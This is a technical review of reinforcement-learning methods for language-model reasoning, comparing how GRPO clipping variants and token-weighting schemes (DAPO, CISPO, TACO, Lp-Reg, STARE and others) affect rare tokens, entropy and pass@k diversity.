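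DAPO was an early response to the upper limit's effect on rare tokens. It raises that limit, usually to 1.28, and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. A rewarded token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128. CISPO, from MiniMax, goes further by keeping every token in the update and capping only the ratio that multiplies each token's gradient.

Later experiments confirm that a higher upper limit raises entropy. In the *DLER* runs, entropy fell at first and then rose, whereas it had been collapsing under the original limit. But Qi and colleagues found that GRPO with the raised limit produced excessively high entropy in all five of their large experiments, which trained models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. Training also collapsed in one of the experiments.

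A further experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base tested the two limits separately, removing them only for tokens that the model had sampled with a probability below 0.1. Without the upper limit, entropy stayed high, but learning was not significantly faster. Without the lower limit, the model learned much faster at first, but its reward then dropped as entropy collapsed. Removing both limits gave fast and stable learning.

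The lower clipping limit protects rare tokens. A penalised token that starts at probability 0.01 stops contributing to the update once it falls to 0.008. Without the limit, its own penalties can keep pushing it down. The upper limit works against rare tokens, as DAPO supposed. But clipping slowed learning mainly through the lower limit, which restricts how strongly training can penalise rare tokens.

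CISPO has had mixed results. In one test, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should reach nearly 100% accuracy. CISPO collapsed sooner than a version with no cap on the ratio. Qi and colleagues suggest that the cap mostly shrinks the contribution of rare tokens, whose ratios vary most. CISPO also collapsed in one of the five large experiments.

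### Limiting the change in probability

The replacement that Qi and colleagues propose, Divergence PPO, keeps the structure of clipping but changes the test. In its simplest version, a token stops contributing when its probability has moved in the direction its advantage favours and

$$|\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)|>\delta$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability from the sampling program. This difference is a lower bound on total variation that needs only the sampled token's probability. Most of the large experiments used $\delta=0.2$, which lets a rewarded token at 0.01 rise to 0.21.

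The same rule removes the protection that rare tokens had against penalties. A token whose probability starts below 0.2 can fall to zero without crossing the threshold. Even the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which Qi and colleagues use to criticise ratio clipping, is allowed at $\delta=0.2$, because the probability changes by only 0.19. A second version, which uses KL divergence with a threshold of 0.05, blocks that fall. For a token that starts at 0.01, it stops a rise at about 0.08 and a fall at about 0.00002.

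In all five large experiments, Divergence PPO learned faster than GRPO with the raised upper limit and finished with higher average scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Entropy stayed in a moderate range. The AIME scores are averages over 32 samples per problem, so they measure typical accuracy and give little evidence of whether rare correct solutions survived. Qi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with a learned reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. The model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 59.4% before training, 77.1% after GRPO and 80.9% after Divergence PPO.

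The 1,460-problem test also showed which updates make training unstable. Qi and colleagues started with no clipping, then blocked updates only on penalised tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates, which made up no more than 0.5% of the total, was enough to stabilise training. A token's probability can fall by 0.5 only if it started at 0.5 or higher, so none of these harmful updates involved rare tokens.

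### Large ratios in failed answers

Ordinary clipping does not limit the penalty on a token whose probability has risen since the model sampled it. The penalty is multiplied by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. Because the current probability cannot exceed 1, this ratio is at most 1.11 for a token sampled at probability 0.9, but can reach 1,000 for one sampled at 0.001. This multiplication can therefore make penalties very large only for tokens that were rare when sampled.

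Suppose the model sampled a token with probability 0.001 in a failed answer, and earlier steps on the same batch then raised that probability to 0.01. The update multiplies the token's penalty by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 10, so with an advantage of −0.38 the next step cuts its logit by $3.76\eta$. A token sampled at 0.01 whose probability hasn't changed since would lose only $2.62\eta$, even in the one wrong answer in a group of eight, where the advantage is −2.65. The multiplication is correct on average, because the current model would pick the first token ten times as often as the old one did, but it concentrates the penalty in the few times the old model sampled that token.

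*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) argues that these penalties are the main way GRPO's clipping narrows a model's solutions. Its method clips the ratio before multiplying it by the advantage, so any token with a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2 stops contributing, whatever the sign of its advantage. The drawback is that the update no longer raises the probability of a rewarded token if that probability has fallen by more than a fifth.

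Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with several methods that differed only in their clipping. The scores below are averages over three mathematics competitions: the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME and the 2023 AMC.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Average accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 17.5 | 49.7 |
| DAPO's raised upper limit | 18.1 | 55.3 |
| GSPO (one ratio per rollout) | 19.0 | 54.2 |
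| Clipping in all cases | 20.7 | 55.3 |

Only ordinary GRPO clipping lowered pass@64 below that of the original model, which suggests that clipping affects how many problems a model can solve. The evidence is limited, because the 5.6-point gap between GRPO and the new method comes from five problems out of 100. On the 2024 AIME with Qwen3-4B-Base, the gap was larger, at 23.4 points, or seven problems out of 30.

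With DAPO's raised clipping limit, the smaller model reached the same pass@64 even without a cap on the large penalties. Capping them is therefore not the only way to avoid the loss.

### When the rollouts are stale

The number of steps per batch changes which tokens influence training most. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* tracked gradient sizes while GRPO trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. When the model was close to the one that generated the rollouts, rare tokens produced much larger gradients than likely ones. As it moved further away, more of the rare tokens' ratios crossed the clipping limits, clipping removed those tokens, and likely tokens became dominant.

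The paper also derives this reversal from a formula for the average contribution of tokens with a given probability. The formula combines the factor $1-\pi$, which favours rare tokens, with the chance that the ratio is still inside the limits. This chance falls as the ratios spread. The formula assumes that the ratios follow a log-normal distribution and that the advantage rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, so it is better at explaining why a reversal should happen than at predicting when it will happen.

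The experiments compared 2 and 16 updates per batch of rollouts. Lambert describes 1 to 4 as common, so rare tokens probably still dominate the updates in many training recipes. The difference in the number of updates also helps explain why researchers have reported gains both from damping rare tokens, tested with 2 updates, and from training only on high-entropy tokens, tested with 16.

Dominance here refers to the size of the gradients, which does not determine whether rare tokens gain or lose probability. With stale rollouts, clipping removes a rare token's own rewards and penalties, but updates to other tokens can still change its probability through the softmax. If the likely tokens that remain in the update are mostly correct, raising their probabilities can lower the rare token's, with no reward of its own to offset the loss.

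Clipping also changes the direction of the whole update. In the paper, the clipped gradient from several steps was similar in size to the gradient from a single step on all the samples, but the two were about 47 degrees apart.

Its proposed remedy, Adaptive Clip Policy Optimization (ACPO), sorts tokens into five groups by probability and sets separate limits for each. The allowed change from a ratio of 1 is 0.2 plus three times the standard deviation of the group's ratios. If the rarest group's ratios had a standard deviation of 0.1, its limits would be 0.5 and 1.5. The table compares ACPO with the earlier methods on six mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-7B, and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

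| Method | Mathematics, 2 updates | Mathematics, 16 updates | Countdown, 2 updates | Countdown, 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 38.7 | 36.0 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| CISPO | 37.9 | 35.5 | 74.3 | 55.1 |
| ACPO | 39.9 | 38.7 | 75.7 | 76.3 |

On mathematics, ACPO's lead over DAPO grows from 1.2 to 2.7 points as the rollouts become staler, which fits the idea that fixed clipping limits do more harm when rollouts are stale. ACPO widens both limits for rare tokens, so we can't tell from its scores whether the gain comes from letting their probabilities rise or fall further. CISPO loses 19 points on Countdown with 16 updates. All these scores are averages over samples, not pass@k.

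### Random rewards

Training with random rewards isolates the effect of clipping more directly. Several groups have done this by rewarding each answer according to a fair coin toss instead of its correctness. The advantages are then unrelated to the tokens, so to first order entropy should not change on average. If entropy still changes differently with and without clipping, the reward cannot explain the difference.

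Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 16 rollouts per prompt, clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, and no KL penalty. They trained the model several times with clipping and several times without. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, although clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

Without clipping, entropy rises through a second-order effect, which can also lower it depending on how concentrated the model's probabilities already are. For a choice between two tokens, Chen and colleagues show that random updates raise entropy on average if the likelier token has a probability above 0.824, and lower it otherwise. As long as the steps are small, their size doesn't change the direction. So if clipping only made the updates smaller, entropy should have risen more slowly instead of falling.

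The fall may occur because the limits are uneven on a logarithmic scale. A rare token reaches the upper limit after its logit rises by 0.18 and the lower limit after it falls by 0.23, so clipping blocks its gains slightly sooner than its losses. Chen and colleagues' proof covers only the upper limit. Their result is the clearest evidence that clipping can narrow a model's outputs independently of the reward, but they compared entropy in only one model. Removing clipping can also make training unstable. When they trained a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, climbed by 11 points, to 76.6%, in the first 100 steps. Its gradients then exploded at about step 150, and accuracy fell sharply.

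Random rewards sometimes improve accuracy too, which is harder to explain. Rulin Shao and colleagues (not the DeepSeekMath group) suggested that the upper limit strengthens answers the model already favours, which are often correct. Chen and colleagues' results count against this, because accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They also calculate that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the objective was on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit.

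Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, add cases where clipping could not have had an effect. They trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on synthetic arithmetic problems for 500 steps. Each step used one group of rollouts and made a single update, so the ratios should have stayed at or near 1. In an early set of 55 runs, no token's ratio left the range from 0.8 to 1.2 at any of the 27,500 steps. Thirty of those runs used random rewards throughout, and five of them gained more than ten percentage points. All five used groups of four, and none of the 15 runs with groups of eight improved that much.

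In the later and larger experiments, at least one ratio left the clipping range in 1,057 of 434,000 steps, or 0.24%. Changes in accuracy varied widely. One checkpoint started at 13.5%, and four of its eight random-reward runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

Mao and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the starting model. They trained two checkpoints on the same rollouts and random rewards, and the later one gained 13.7 points on average, compared with 2.9 for the earlier one. Their runs are less informative about rare tokens because the sampler drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, so the rarest tokens at each point could never be rewarded or penalised.

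## Training experiments that give rare tokens more or less weight

Clipping changes the influence of rare tokens only as a side effect, but several research groups have changed that influence deliberately. Some improved on GRPO by giving rare tokens less weight in the update, and others by giving them more.

### Training on one class of token at a time

YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and let only one class of token contribute to the update in each run. They classed tokens by the sign of the advantage and by whether the token was a peak or a valley. Most rare tokens are valleys.

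| Tokens in the update | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded peaks | fell | stable, but the reward soon levelled off |
| Penalised peaks | rose | collapse into increasingly random text |
| Rewarded valleys | rose | collapse into increasingly random text |
| Penalised valleys | fell | early gains, then collapse into repetitive or generic text |

In all four runs, entropy moved in the direction the first-order formula predicts. Penalising only valleys can help at first because some unlikely tokens are mistakes. But the penalties also have a squeezing effect, and this run had no rewards to offset it. Rewarding only valleys can spread probability to other unlikely tokens, so the text gradually becomes more random.

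Entropy moved in the same directions in Qwen3-4B, but penalising only valleys did not make that model collapse immediately. YSS and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B's lower entropy may explain the difference.

Training on only one class removes the updates that normally counteract it, so these runs show the direction of each class's effect but not how much it matters in ordinary GRPO. In the two-class runs, training on peaks of both signs collapsed quickly. Training on valleys of both signs was fairly stable, but did worse than DAPO on SmolLM3-3B and about as well on Qwen3-4B. Training only on penalties progressed quickly at first but later collapsed, while training only on rewards matched DAPO.

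Another experiment suggests that penalties on rare tokens can also stabilise training. YSS and colleagues tightened DAPO's lower clipping limit while training SmolLM3-3B to answer questions by searching tables and text. The tighter limit mainly removes penalties on rare tokens, because their ratios vary most. Entropy did not fall, and training collapsed. Penalties on rare tokens cause repetitive text when applied alone, but they may keep entropy from rising uncontrollably when the update also includes other tokens.

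### Training without penalties

From these runs, YSS and colleagues developed Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), which drops every answer whose advantage is not positive. WAPO keeps the importance ratio and the upper clipping limit, and divides by a fixed length. With rewards of 1 and 0, a large group and no division by the standard deviation, its update for a prompt with success rate $q$ follows

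$$(1-q)\,\nabla q$$

This weight falls to zero on prompts the model always solves, whereas GRPO's weight grows as the success rate approaches 1. WAPO therefore changes the balance between easy and hard prompts as well as removing penalties, and a comparison with GRPO cannot separate the effects of these two changes. The remaining advantages also no longer sum to zero, so each update directly lowers the logits of answers missing from the group, as happens with raw rewards.

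On the search task, Qwen3-4B scored 37.4 with WAPO, 27.6 with GSPO and 20.7 with GRPO. On the mathematics problems from the single-class runs, WAPO scored 1.2 to 3.2 points below the best baseline on each of three models. YSS and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 9 for the GRPO baseline because that value worked best in their setup. It allows ratios up to 10 and removes the lower limit, so the baseline had almost no clipping. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about GRPO with ordinary limits.

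### The case for damping

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that rare tokens have too much influence on the rest of the model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They sorted the sampled tokens into four probability ranges and compared updates from all the tokens, from only those with probabilities below 0.25, and from only those above 0.75.

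The update from rare tokens alone changed the model's probabilities in nearly the same pattern as the full update, while the update from likely tokens alone produced a very different one. The probabilities of likely tokens even changed more when the update included only rare tokens than when it included only likely ones. This happens because all contexts share parameters and because, as Yang and colleagues prove, the size of a token's gradient at every layer also scales with $1-\pi$, within constant bounds.

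They think rare tokens do harm by interfering with updates to likely tokens in correct answers. Slightly fewer than half of the rewarded tokens with a probability above 0.75 became more likely after an update. The gradients of these likely tokens are too small to outweigh the interference from rare tokens.

Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by

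$$\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, a token with a probability of 0.01 keeps 70% of its advantage, and one with a probability of 0.95 keeps 98.5%. The factor applies equally to rewards and penalties. Low-Probability Token Isolation (Lopti) instead splits each update in two, first updating tokens with a probability of at most 0.5 and then the more likely ones. If the first step wrongly lowers the probability of a likely token in a correct answer, that token's gradient grows, so the second step corrects the error more strongly.

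Advantage Reweighting does not help a rare correct token. In the first worked context (common correct token 0.6, wrong token 0.3, rare correct token 0.1), setting $\alpha=0.3$ reduces the common token's average gain in log-probability from $0.132\eta$ to $0.109\eta$, but slightly increases the rare token's average drop, from $0.018\eta$ to $0.020\eta$.

Accuracy nevertheless improved. Advantage Reweighting raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on the logic puzzles by 35.9% relative to GRPO, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. The gains were largest on puzzles with many characters and became clearer after the fourth pass through the data. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. Across two training sets, average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points, and combining the methods did not help further.

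Two control runs support the explanation based on interference. When Yang and colleagues updated the likely tokens first, Lopti did worse than GRPO and collapsed after the fourth pass, so splitting the update is not enough. Leaving out the likely tokens also hurt GRPO. The amount of damping, set by $\alpha$, matters too. On the puzzles, values outside 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than plain GRPO, while the best value for mathematics was 0.1.

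In *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025) reach a similar method from a different argument. They derive a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than in training, and approximate one of its terms by the size of the gradient. Their method gives more weight to tokens the model is more confident in, which shrinks the largest gradients. Halving the weight of every token would also halve the gradient, so the bound alone is a weak reason to give rare tokens less weight.

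Le and colleagues report larger gains than Yang and colleagues. Accuracy on the knights-and-knaves puzzles rose from 0.42 to 0.63 for Qwen2.5-3B, and average accuracy on question answering with search rose from 13.8 to 27.3. However, their formula multiplies the importance ratio by the token's weight before clipping. If the weight is below the lower clipping limit, the first update on a batch reduces the token's reward but removes its penalty completely.

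### Damping only the rewards

In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the narrower objection that GRPO rewards mistakes that occur in correct answers. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in rewarded answers that Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote during its first 50 GRPO updates. The marked passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint they analysed. These counts alone do not show how common the errors were or how many of the tokens were rare.

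In one of their examples, a correct answer to a geometry problem began with a pointless table, a broken formula, some Korean text and the word "Daisy". It was the only correct answer in a group of eight, so GRPO gave every token in that opening an advantage of +2.65.

Their method, Tail-Aware Credit Calibration (TACO), measures how surprising a token is compared with the average surprisal in its context. For a token with probability $p$ in a context with entropy $H$, the score and the resulting weight are

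$$r=-\log p-H-\log\frac{1}{\alpha},\qquad w=1-\lambda\,(1-e^{-r})\ \text{ if } r>0$$

with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.9$. Other tokens keep a weight of 1. TACO therefore affects only tokens with a probability below $0.01\,e^{-H}$. This threshold is about 0.0094 when the model is 99% sure of one token, and 0.0025 when four tokens are equally likely. A token at a tenth of the threshold keeps 19% of its reward, and no token keeps less than 10%. Penalties stay the same.

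This creates a bias that GRPO does not have. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, and an extremely rare token has no effect on the outcome. Under GRPO, its rewards of +1 and penalties of −1 cancel on average. With a weight of 0.19 on the rewards, the average becomes −0.405, so training makes the token less likely.

The bias seems to help accuracy. The table gives averages over six mathematics and two science benchmarks, from three runs each.

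| Model | GRPO | Advantage Reweighting | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.6 | 29.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.6 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1 | 44.3 | 46.3 |

The standard deviations across runs are mostly below 0.5 points, so the gains over GRPO are unlikely to be noise. When Lou and colleagues doubled the length of training, GRPO's accuracy on the 2024 AIME levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising.

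Variants of TACO on the smallest model show that the choice of tokens matters. Full TACO scored 31.7 in this comparison. Reducing the rewards of the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave 27.0, and selecting tokens by probability but not entropy gave 29.8. Removing the flagged tokens' rewards completely gave 29.1, so even this very rare group seems to contain tokens worth learning. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1, which flags many more tokens, made performance drop early in training.

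### The case for protection

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning and which it calls reasoning sparks. Under GRPO, the model kept using these words, but increasingly only where it was already confident, so it came to sample "wait" at a low probability only rarely.

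An entropy bonus did not solve this problem. It also made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" appear more often, and training collapsed sooner than with plain GRPO. Huang and colleagues found that among tokens with a probability below 0.1, reasoning words had a higher average probability than irrelevant ones throughout training. They use this gap to separate useful rare tokens from noise.

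Their method, Low-probability Regularization (Lp-Reg), builds a second distribution from the model's own predictions. It removes every token whose probability is at most 2% of the most likely token's, then rescales the rest to add up to 1. A KL penalty pulls the model towards this filtered distribution, but only where the sampled token meets three conditions:

- It is among the rarest 0.5% or 1% of tokens in the batch.
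- It survived the filter.
- Its advantage is negative.

Lp-Reg also removes the lower clipping limit and allows importance ratios up to 10.

With one update per batch, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.2% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with Lp-Reg and 57.4% with GRPO. The best competing method, which trains only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, reached 57.5%. With eight updates per batch, Lp-Reg scored 57.1% and GRPO 51.1%. These are each method's best scores at any point in training, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B with Lp-Reg for 3,000 steps without a collapse.

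It is less clear that protecting reasoning words caused the gains. For a single context, the KL penalty changes each logit by

$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,(\pi_{\text{filtered}}(v)-\pi_v)$$

Suppose the favourite token has a probability of 0.9, "wait" has 0.03, and the remaining 0.07 belongs to tokens that the filter removes. If the model samples "wait" in a failed answer with an advantage of −0.38, the ordinary penalty lowers its logit by $0.37\eta$. With one update per batch, the filtered distribution comes from the current model, and the KL penalty raises the logit of "wait" by only $0.002\eta$. It raises the favourite's logit by more, $0.068\eta$, so overall the KL penalty slightly lowers the probability of "wait".

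With several updates per batch, the filtered distribution comes from the older model, so the penalty can raise the probability of "wait" again after it has fallen. Yet Lp-Reg scored highest with one update per batch. In that setting, the penalty doesn't protect tokens this way within a single context, and its main direct effect is to suppress noise.

The control runs are consistent with that interpretation. Without the noise filter, entropy rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. Applying the regulariser to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy, instead of the least likely 1%, did not help. Because contexts share parameters, protection in one context could still extend to others to some degree, which the single-context formula leaves out.

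### Raising the rewards of rare tokens

STARE, a method from Luo and colleagues, multiplies the advantage of the 10% of tokens with the highest surprisal in rewarded answers by 1.1, but only while the average entropy of the batch is below 0.3. A second version also multiplies the penalties on the 10% of tokens with the highest surprisal in failed answers by 0.9.

In the first worked context, a weight of 1.1 reduces the rare correct token's average loss from $0.018\eta$ to $0.014\eta$, and a weight of about 1.5 would eliminate it. However, Luo and colleagues saw training diverge at weights of 2 and above when they didn't use the entropy limit. This is consistent with the collapse that YSS and colleagues saw when they trained only on rewarded valleys.

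Luo and colleagues report that STARE scores 4 to 8 points higher than DAPO and other baselines on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They copied many of the baseline scores from other papers, where training data and settings may differ. The fairest comparison is with their own improved version of GRPO, which drops the KL penalty, skips groups without a reward signal and weights all tokens equally. STARE beat this baseline by 3.4 to 7.1 points in all six settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 37.1% to 44.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 17.7% to 23.8% on the 2025 AIME.

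Softening the penalties for rare tokens in wrong answers seems to add little once rare tokens in correct answers get extra credit. The version that does both improved the average over six benchmarks by another 0.1 to 1.0 points.

Part of STARE's gain may come from keeping entropy up rather than from changing the weight of rare tokens in particular. Luo and colleagues also tried strengthening the penalties on likely tokens, which raises entropy without changing the weight of rare tokens. That variant scored 39.6% and 21.6% on the two competitions, between the baseline and STARE.

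### Penalties on steps that correct answers share

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how penalties affect the correct answers in the same group. For each question, they started from the same model, sampled eight answers, made one GRPO update and checked how much the log-likelihood of the correct answers had changed. For many questions it barely rose, and for some it fell. They call this lazy likelihood displacement.

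They then repeated the update without the penalties. The correct answers usually gained much more, several times as much for many of the worst-affected questions. Because the starting model and the sampled answers were the same, this is direct evidence that the penalties had limited the gains. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, some correct answers gained less without the penalties.

The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were almost right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly but missed 29 when comparing them with the odd numbers, so it gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised the correct steps along with the mistake, even though those steps also appeared in the correct answers.

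The theory behind this accounts for parameters shared across contexts, which the single-context derivation leaves out. A penalty on one token lowers another token's likelihood more when the model represents their contexts similarly and when their prediction errors, the vectors $\mathbf 1[v=a]-\pi_v$ from the logit formula, are similar. If the same token appears in a right and a wrong answer with a probability of 0.1 in both, the similarity of the errors is at least 0.81. If its probability is 0.95 in both, the similarity is at most 0.005. This interference therefore mainly affects tokens that appear in both answers and had a low probability under the model.

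Deng and colleagues add up these effects to give each token in a wrong answer a score, the Negative Token Hidden Reward (NTHR), and reduce the penalty on tokens with high scores. In the single-update test, this raised the likelihood of correct answers more than GRPO did, and more than reducing the penalty on the same number of random tokens.

After full training, the gains were small: average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO in five comparisons, using models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The largest gain depended on one benchmark, the AMC, where the model solved five more problems out of 40. Removing all penalties made average accuracy 1.3 points worse than GRPO, so a larger immediate rise in the likelihood of correct answers does not guarantee a better model.

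### Which disagreements are real

The methods differ in more than whether they raise or lower the weight of rare tokens.

| Method | Change | Tokens affected | Model sizes (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Reweighting (Yang and colleagues) | smaller rewards and penalties | all, most strongly the rarest | 3 and 7 |
| TACO (Lou and colleagues) | smaller rewards | probability below $0.01\,e^{-H}$ | 1.7 to 7 |
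| Lp-Reg (Huang and colleagues) | KL penalty meant to offset penalties | rarest 0.5% or 1%, minus presumed noise | 14 and 32 |
| STARE (Luo and colleagues) | larger rewards; optionally smaller penalties | rarest 10% | 1.5 to 32 |
| NTHR (Deng and colleagues) | smaller penalties | tokens that interfere with correct answers | 0.5 to 3 |

TACO reduces the reward only of tokens that Lp-Reg would filter out as noise, so it never penalises a token that Lp-Reg protects, even though the two methods look like opposites. $H$ is an average surprisal, so it is at least the surprisal of the most likely token, and $e^{-H}$ cannot exceed that token's probability. TACO's threshold is therefore at most 1% of the top probability, while Lp-Reg discards every token with up to 2% of it.

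Advantage Reweighting and STARE also treat failed answers similarly. In Advantage Reweighting, with the setting Yang and colleagues use for mathematics, a very rare token keeps about 90% of its penalty. The second version of STARE multiplies the penalty by 0.9.

The methods conflict on how to weight rewards for rare tokens. Advantage Reweighting cuts a very rare token's reward by about 10%, while STARE raises it by 10%. STARE's top 10% can include the extremely rare tokens whose rewards TACO cuts by up to 90%. A direct test would apply STARE's extra weight only to tokens above TACO's threshold, on the same model and data.

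Differences in the baselines may explain why both changes help. Luo and colleagues' baseline GRPO runs made one update per batch, and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell almost to zero within about 1,000 steps. Lou and colleagues used DAPO's raised upper clipping limit and at least four updates per batch, and in their longer runs GRPO's entropy fluctuated widely. Raising rare tokens' rewards corrects entropy that is too low, while lowering them can steady entropy that is too high or erratic. The experiments with stale rollouts showed that the number of updates also changes which tokens dominate the gradient.

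Training length also matters, because a short run can show that damping speeds up learning but not whether it later leaves the model with few alternatives. In the mathematics experiments of Yang and colleagues, test accuracy levelled off within 100 steps. Lou and colleagues trained for 150 to 300 steps in their main comparison. Luo and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps, and their GRPO baseline reached its best AIME accuracy only around step 1,000.

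The results on removing all penalties conflict less than they seem to. Deng and colleagues found that removing them slightly lowered performance in mathematics, and WAPO also trailed the best baselines on the NuminaMath problems. WAPO's large gains came from question answering with search, where DAPO collapsed in four of six runs and GRPO and GSPO often stopped improving early.

### Accuracy is not diversity

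The main results for TACO, Lp-Reg and NTHR are average accuracies or scores from a single most-likely answer. Both measures can improve while a model loses rare correct solutions.

Only a few of the experiments report pass@k, and none reports it for k above 32. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, STARE's pass@32 on the two AIME competitions stayed above the GRPO baseline's throughout training. YSS and colleagues tested NuminaMath-trained models on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. Measured by pass@32, WAPO solved two more problems than GRPO with both Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, and one fewer with Gemma3-4B.

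In Yang and colleagues' measurements, damping rare tokens did not reduce pass@k. On the 2024 AIME, the original Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@16 of 30.0%. After training on one dataset, it had 28.9% with GRPO, 35.6% with Advantage Reweighting and 32.2% with Lopti. Both methods also scored higher than GRPO after training on the other dataset. The largest of these differences is two problems out of 30.

These values of $k$ are too small to track very rare solutions. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, losing that solution lowers its pass@32 on that problem by only 3 percentage points, but its pass@256 by 23.

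## Measurements of trained models: sharper distributions and lost solutions

Testing whether a model has lost its rarest solutions requires hundreds of samples per problem and a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, and formal theorem proving allows both. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. They made one pass through 9,600 theorems, with 32 proofs per theorem and a KL penalty, and then sampled up to 512 proofs for each of 200 held-out theorems.

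The trained model solved substantially more theorems than the original model when given 1 to 16 attempts per theorem. Its lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, and the original model solved more at the largest numbers of attempts.

He et al. use a calculation to explain which proofs matter at large numbers of attempts. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every correct proof by 1.2, the upper clipping limit. For a theorem with a 50% success rate, pass@1 rises to 60%, but pass@512 was already close to 100%. For a theorem with a success rate of one in 512, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, while pass@1 rises by only 0.04 percentage points. A gain at 512 attempts must therefore come from making very rare correct proofs more likely.

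### Rank bias

To see whether GRPO did this, He and colleagues went back to the first 800 training theorems. They ranked each theorem's sampled proofs by probability under the original model, then counted how often a correct proof at each rank had become more likely by the end of training. The more likely a correct proof was at the start, the more often its probability rose, and nearly all of the rarest correct proofs became less likely. He and colleagues call this pattern rank bias.

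This is more direct evidence than a pass@k curve because it tracks particular correct answers through training. But the count shows only whether a proof's probability rose, not by how much. A proof's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a proof can rank low because it is long rather than because its idea is unusual. Each theorem appeared in only one of about 600 batches, so most of the change in a proof's probability probably came from training on other theorems.

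### Rewarding unlikely proofs

The main remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays less for a correct proof the more likely it was within its group:

$$r_i=R_i\Big(1-0.25\,\frac{G-\mathrm{rank}_i}{G}\Big)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, and the most likely proof has rank 0. In a group of 32, the reward for a correct proof is 0.75 if it is the most likely and 0.99 if it is the least likely.

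On easy theorems, correctness no longer determines the direction of each update, although He and colleagues write that it does. If 31 of the 32 proofs are correct, the average reward is about 0.84, and the 12 correct proofs that the model was most likely to generate are penalised because their rewards fall below that average.

The second remedy is to make more passes over each batch before sampling a new one. The table gives the number of training theorems for which at least one of the 32 proofs was correct. The model wrote these proofs before it had trained on the theorem.

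| Training | Passes per batch | KL weight | Theorems solved out of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 7,707 |
| Default GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| More passes | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| More passes | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and more passes | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The last four runs also used a stronger KL penalty than the default. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone prevented the drop in performance at large numbers of attempts but barely improved on the original model, and rare correct proofs still seldom became more likely. Both remedies improved held-out results at large numbers of attempts, but the unlikeliness reward slightly lowered accuracy at one or two attempts.

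With the two remedies combined, rare correct proofs gained probability more often than common ones. Extra passes alone made correct proofs of every rank gain probability more often, but the bias remained. He et al. suggest that the first pass pushes likely proofs past the clipping limit, so later passes act on the rare ones. But rare tokens tend to reach the limit first, and the gain at every rank could come from more training per batch.

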